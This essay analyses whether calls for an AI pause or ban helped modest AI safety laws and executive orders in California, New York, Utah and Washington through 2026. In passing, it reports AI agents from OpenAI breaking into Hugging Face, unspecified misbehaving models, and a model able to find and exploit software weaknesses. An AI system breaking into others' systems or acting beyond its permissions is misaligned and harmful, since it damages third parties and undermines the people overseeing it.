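| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

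Under SB 1047, a first violation involving the cheapest covered model could have cost about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. These penalties could have applied only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The duties changed more than the penalties did, from a testing mandate and a rule against dangerous releases in SB 1047 to mainly transparency requirements in SB 53.

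In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was used somewhere risky. He didn't say he was vetoing the bill for being too extreme, and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. A louder campaign for a pause wouldn't have answered either of his objections.

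After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. When Newsom signed the bill, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. Wiener also spoke of supporting innovation while setting guardrails. Neither presented the law as the alternative to a ban.

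The two bills resemble door-in-the-face in one respect, because the same legislator asked the same governor for something large, was refused, and came back with something smaller. But the year between the requests is much longer than the delays in door-in-the-face experiments, and the expert report gave Newsom an independent reason to sign. Even if the refusal did help, the large request was a strict testing law, not a ban. Someone who wanted to repeat the success would start with another strict testing law and would have to accept losing the testing requirement.

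### Whether modest requests meet modest opposition

Some campaigners for a pause instead conclude from the veto that advocates gain nothing by moderating their demands. SB 1047 applied to very few developers and mostly required them to write safety plans, follow them and let auditors in. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, and some critics predicted that it would drive the industry out of the state. These campaigners argue that if companies fight even a light bill as though it would close them down, advocates might as well demand a pause and make opponents put their effort into resisting that.

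The bill's history gives this argument some support. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill within days. Opponents also kept linking it to people who fear extinction, which was easy because the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, had co-sponsored it. A bill's supporters can therefore make it look extreme regardless of its contents.

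But the same amendments changed Anthropic's position. The company had asked for most of them, and afterwards it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later supported SB 53, which required less and became law. So companies did oppose smaller requests less, though the difference was smaller than a moderate might hope. Even if they hadn't, the argument would be incomplete, because the opposition to SB 1047 shows that a modest bill can be hard to fight for, and a ban could still be harder.

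A 2026 Utah bill is better evidence for the pessimists. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a transparency law, HB 286, that closely resembled SB 53. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold, put the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and gave them 15 days to report safety incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

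The timing is awkward for advocates of the tactic. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In October the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Four months later, the White House found Utah's near copy of SB 53 unacceptable. California and Utah differ in many ways, and one pair of bills can't prove that the October statement did harm. But the statement did not make one of the country's mildest frontier AI bills seem mild enough for the White House to accept. Utah's voters seem to have minded the bill less. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

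### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025. The original bill required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and protect whistleblowers. The legislature removed the audits and the whistleblower clauses before passing the bill in June. The version it passed would still have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

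Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after the sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the rule against dangerous releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

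The superintelligence statement appeared between the bill's passage and its signing. If the contrast argument were right, Hochul should have found the bill easier to accept in December than in June, but she negotiated it down. She might have weakened it further without the statement, but there is no sign in the record that the statement played a part in the negotiations. Hochul and Bores both compared the bill to existing measures milder than a ban. Hochul said she was building on California's framework, and Bores had long defended the bill by pointing out that companies had already promised to do much of what it required.

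Pressure against state AI laws was also growing. About a week before Hochul signed, Trump used an executive order to direct the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. A governor who expected a federal lawsuit had good reason to prefer a text that California had already adopted.

By 2026, states could model their AI laws on those of other states. Representative Lori Trahan's office says in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that Illinois joined California and New York with its own frontier law, SB 315, and that federal rules drafted in Congress would override all three. California's SB 813, a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, dates from early 2025, so the superintelligence statement can't have prompted it. The bill's first draft offered developers some protection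 from lawsuits in return for certification, which would have given companies a reason to support it even if they didn't fear a ban.

### How federal testing came back

In February 2026 the White House rejected a reporting law for Utah. In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to hand over their most powerful models for government tests before release. The demand to ban superintelligence was public throughout, so it can't easily explain why the administration changed its position between February and June.

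A new model can change the White House's position. In April Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed Washington and prompted the White House to reverse course. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* adds OpenAI's own cyber model as a second cause. The comparison with HB 286 in February is imperfect, because HB 286 was a binding state law and the June order is voluntary and federal. But every account of the order's origins mentions Mythos or security, and none mentions campaigners for a ban.

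The officials who drafted the order asked for more than they got. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump postponed its signing ceremony in May. Less than two weeks later, he signed a revised version that allows up to 30 days and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

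David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, had lobbied against the longer review. He called the cut to 30 days "a game changer", CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. In the American record, this comes closest to a large request making a smaller one easier to accept. But the requests differed only in the number of days, both sides had already accepted that there would be some kind of review, and the larger request came from inside the government. Sacks said he approved of the change because companies could comply without delaying their releases, so he may have liked 30 days regardless of the earlier number.

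Company support made the order easier to sign. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to submit new models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day of the signing, OpenAI asked for measures beyond the order, including mandatory testing and independent audits. According to The Decoder, its motives were probably a mixture of real concern and commercial interest, since mandatory reviews favour large companies that can afford them.

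PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the new order's logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's, because both give the government a view of powerful models before the public gets them. If that is right, the measure was introduced in response to one president's concerns in 2023, abolished, and revived in response to another's in 2026, while the demand for a pause continued.

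It's unclear how modest the new system is, because the administration didn't publish the details. In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner described it as "de facto" licensing in the title of his Lawfare article (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If companies feel unable to refuse a voluntary test, the United States may now have something close to licensing, even though no legislator voted for it.

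### Congress before and after the ban bill

In Congress, the main modest bill came before the proposed ban. Trahan and Jay Obernolte released their draft framework, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Sanders and Casar announced their ban in September.

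| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act introduced |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a superintelligence ban |
| 9 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| 12 September | Heads of leading AI companies call for slower development |
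| 16 September | Ten House members urge their leaders to act on AI |
| 23 September | Sanders introduces the ban in the Senate |
| 29 September | White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterms |

The bill's sponsors gave reasons other than the superintelligence statement of October 2025, although a defender of the tactic could reply that the statement preceded everything in the table. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte on catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership, and the bill's summary says it would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Conflicting state laws may make a single federal law attractive to a Republican sponsor. California and New York created that pressure by passing modest laws.

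The bills announced after the ban are a better test, because their backers could have presented themselves as the sensible alternative to Sanders. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the Hugging Face attack instead. The ten House members, three of them Republicans, who wrote to their leaders in mid-September also cited the attack. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that Congress could take up. Rep. Lori Trahan's press release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), doesn't mention the ban, which was then less than two weeks old.

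John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter. The bill stalled despite the letter. WLRN reports that by September 2026 the senators were revising it, and that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models. The break-ins are a plausible reason they returned to the bill, but their work also coincided with the ban announcement, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two.

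None of these bills had become law by early December. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Saxena reports that the parts of Obernolte and Trahan's draft that cleared a committee in the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the same reporter that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, these measures don't need a demand for a ban to make them look moderate, and the obstacles are Congress's slowness and the dispute over state laws.

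The strongest case for the tactic in 2026 comes from a later change to the FRONTIER Act. The ban proposals drew attention to recursive self-improvement by AI systems, which El-Sayed wants to prohibit. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar ban, plans a bill to halt it until safeguards are in place. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to her FRONTIER Act. This is the predicted pattern, in which a modest rule follows demands for a prohibition on the same subject.

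The change has other possible explanations. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for developers to report unsafe recursive self-improvement but does not ban it, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan's party had also just won a House majority of at least 259 to 173, and a sponsor who no longer needs Republican votes there can write the bill she prefers. The bill may also lose Obernolte because of the change. He is the Republican who gave it its best claim to bipartisan support, which it still needs in the Senate.

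### The accord and the veto

On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what Trump calls "Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee them. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

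A mild accord reached within a week of a demand for a ban looks like the contrast effect. But the accord is weaker than anything on the ladder of demands, since even compute reporting imposes a legal duty. Companies might use it to argue that legislation is now unnecessary, and if it replaces a testing mandate, supporters of the mandate will be worse off. Casar had dismissed this approach a week earlier, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

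The signatories also had more immediate reasons to act. Tom's Hardware links the accord to news of misbehaving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies had already called for slower development on 12 September. Sanders treated their position as too weak. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes," he said in the announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The company heads' request fell between the accord and the ban, and it is at least as likely as Sanders's demand to have made self-policing look moderate.

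One writer does use the comparison that the second prediction requires. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the new Congress wants "heavy-handed" regulation but the president can veto it, which creates an opening for light-touch rules that address the main concerns. Stronger proposals can therefore become an argument for weaker ones, although his argument relies mostly on the veto. A campaigner who asks for a ban also can't choose which smaller measure benefits, and it may be a law too light to include mandatory testing.

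Elections explain little about the laws of 2025 and early 2026, but they could explain much of what follows. In November, voters passed over 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. They also elected people who want a halt, including William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who built his House campaign around opposition to local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. The demand for a halt now has more votes in Congress. If modest bills do well in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether that demand helped or the Democratic majority would have passed them anyway.

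### What moved the Overton window

Holly Elmore cites several signs that the Overton window has moved, including Mitt Romney's warning about extinction. When she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that voters didn't care enough about the subject and that extinction was too strange for politics. By June 2026, Elmore says, Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns. She also cites David Sacks and the White House's use of export controls that cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

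The export controls applied to one company's most capable model, at a time when officials were preoccupied with what such models could do to computer systems. They therefore look more like a response to the model than to PauseAI. They still mark a clear change, since they would have surprised most observers in 2023, and Elmore reasonably calls them a partial pause.

Elmore's other examples also suggest causes that predate the recent demands or lie outside the movement. She notes that Romney had written a bill on AI dangers by 2024, so the superintelligence statement of 2025 can't have converted him. She also recalls that a pause polled well straight after the 2023 letter, so the public was sympathetic to the idea almost from the start. People later came to see the subject as more important, and more capable models, data centres and public warnings from company heads could all have contributed.

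In 2025 Sacks said that the country should "let the private sector cook". In June 2026 he shared a newspaper column arguing that AI development should stop at once if the warnings of chief executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei were true, adding the word "Yes". Elmore takes this as a sign of how far the moral argument had spread. But Sacks may instead have been mocking Amodei for issuing warnings that his own company didn't act on. Only weeks before, Sacks had been lobbying against a voluntary 90-day review. A person can endorse a conditional halt online and still resist a modest measure when it is close to becoming policy.

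Campaigners may deserve another kind of credit, for developing the idea of a pause in advance. When Mythos appeared and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the idea already had a name, organisations behind it and several years of arguments, so a frightened legislator could adopt it without having to invent it. That is a good reason for sincere advocates to keep repeating a demand that seems hopeless. Repeating it helps the pause more than it helps testing, though, because testing already had its own advocates and draft laws.

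The window also moved unevenly. Trump could veto a testing mandate, and in September, after the break-ins and company heads' requests for a slower pace, he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".
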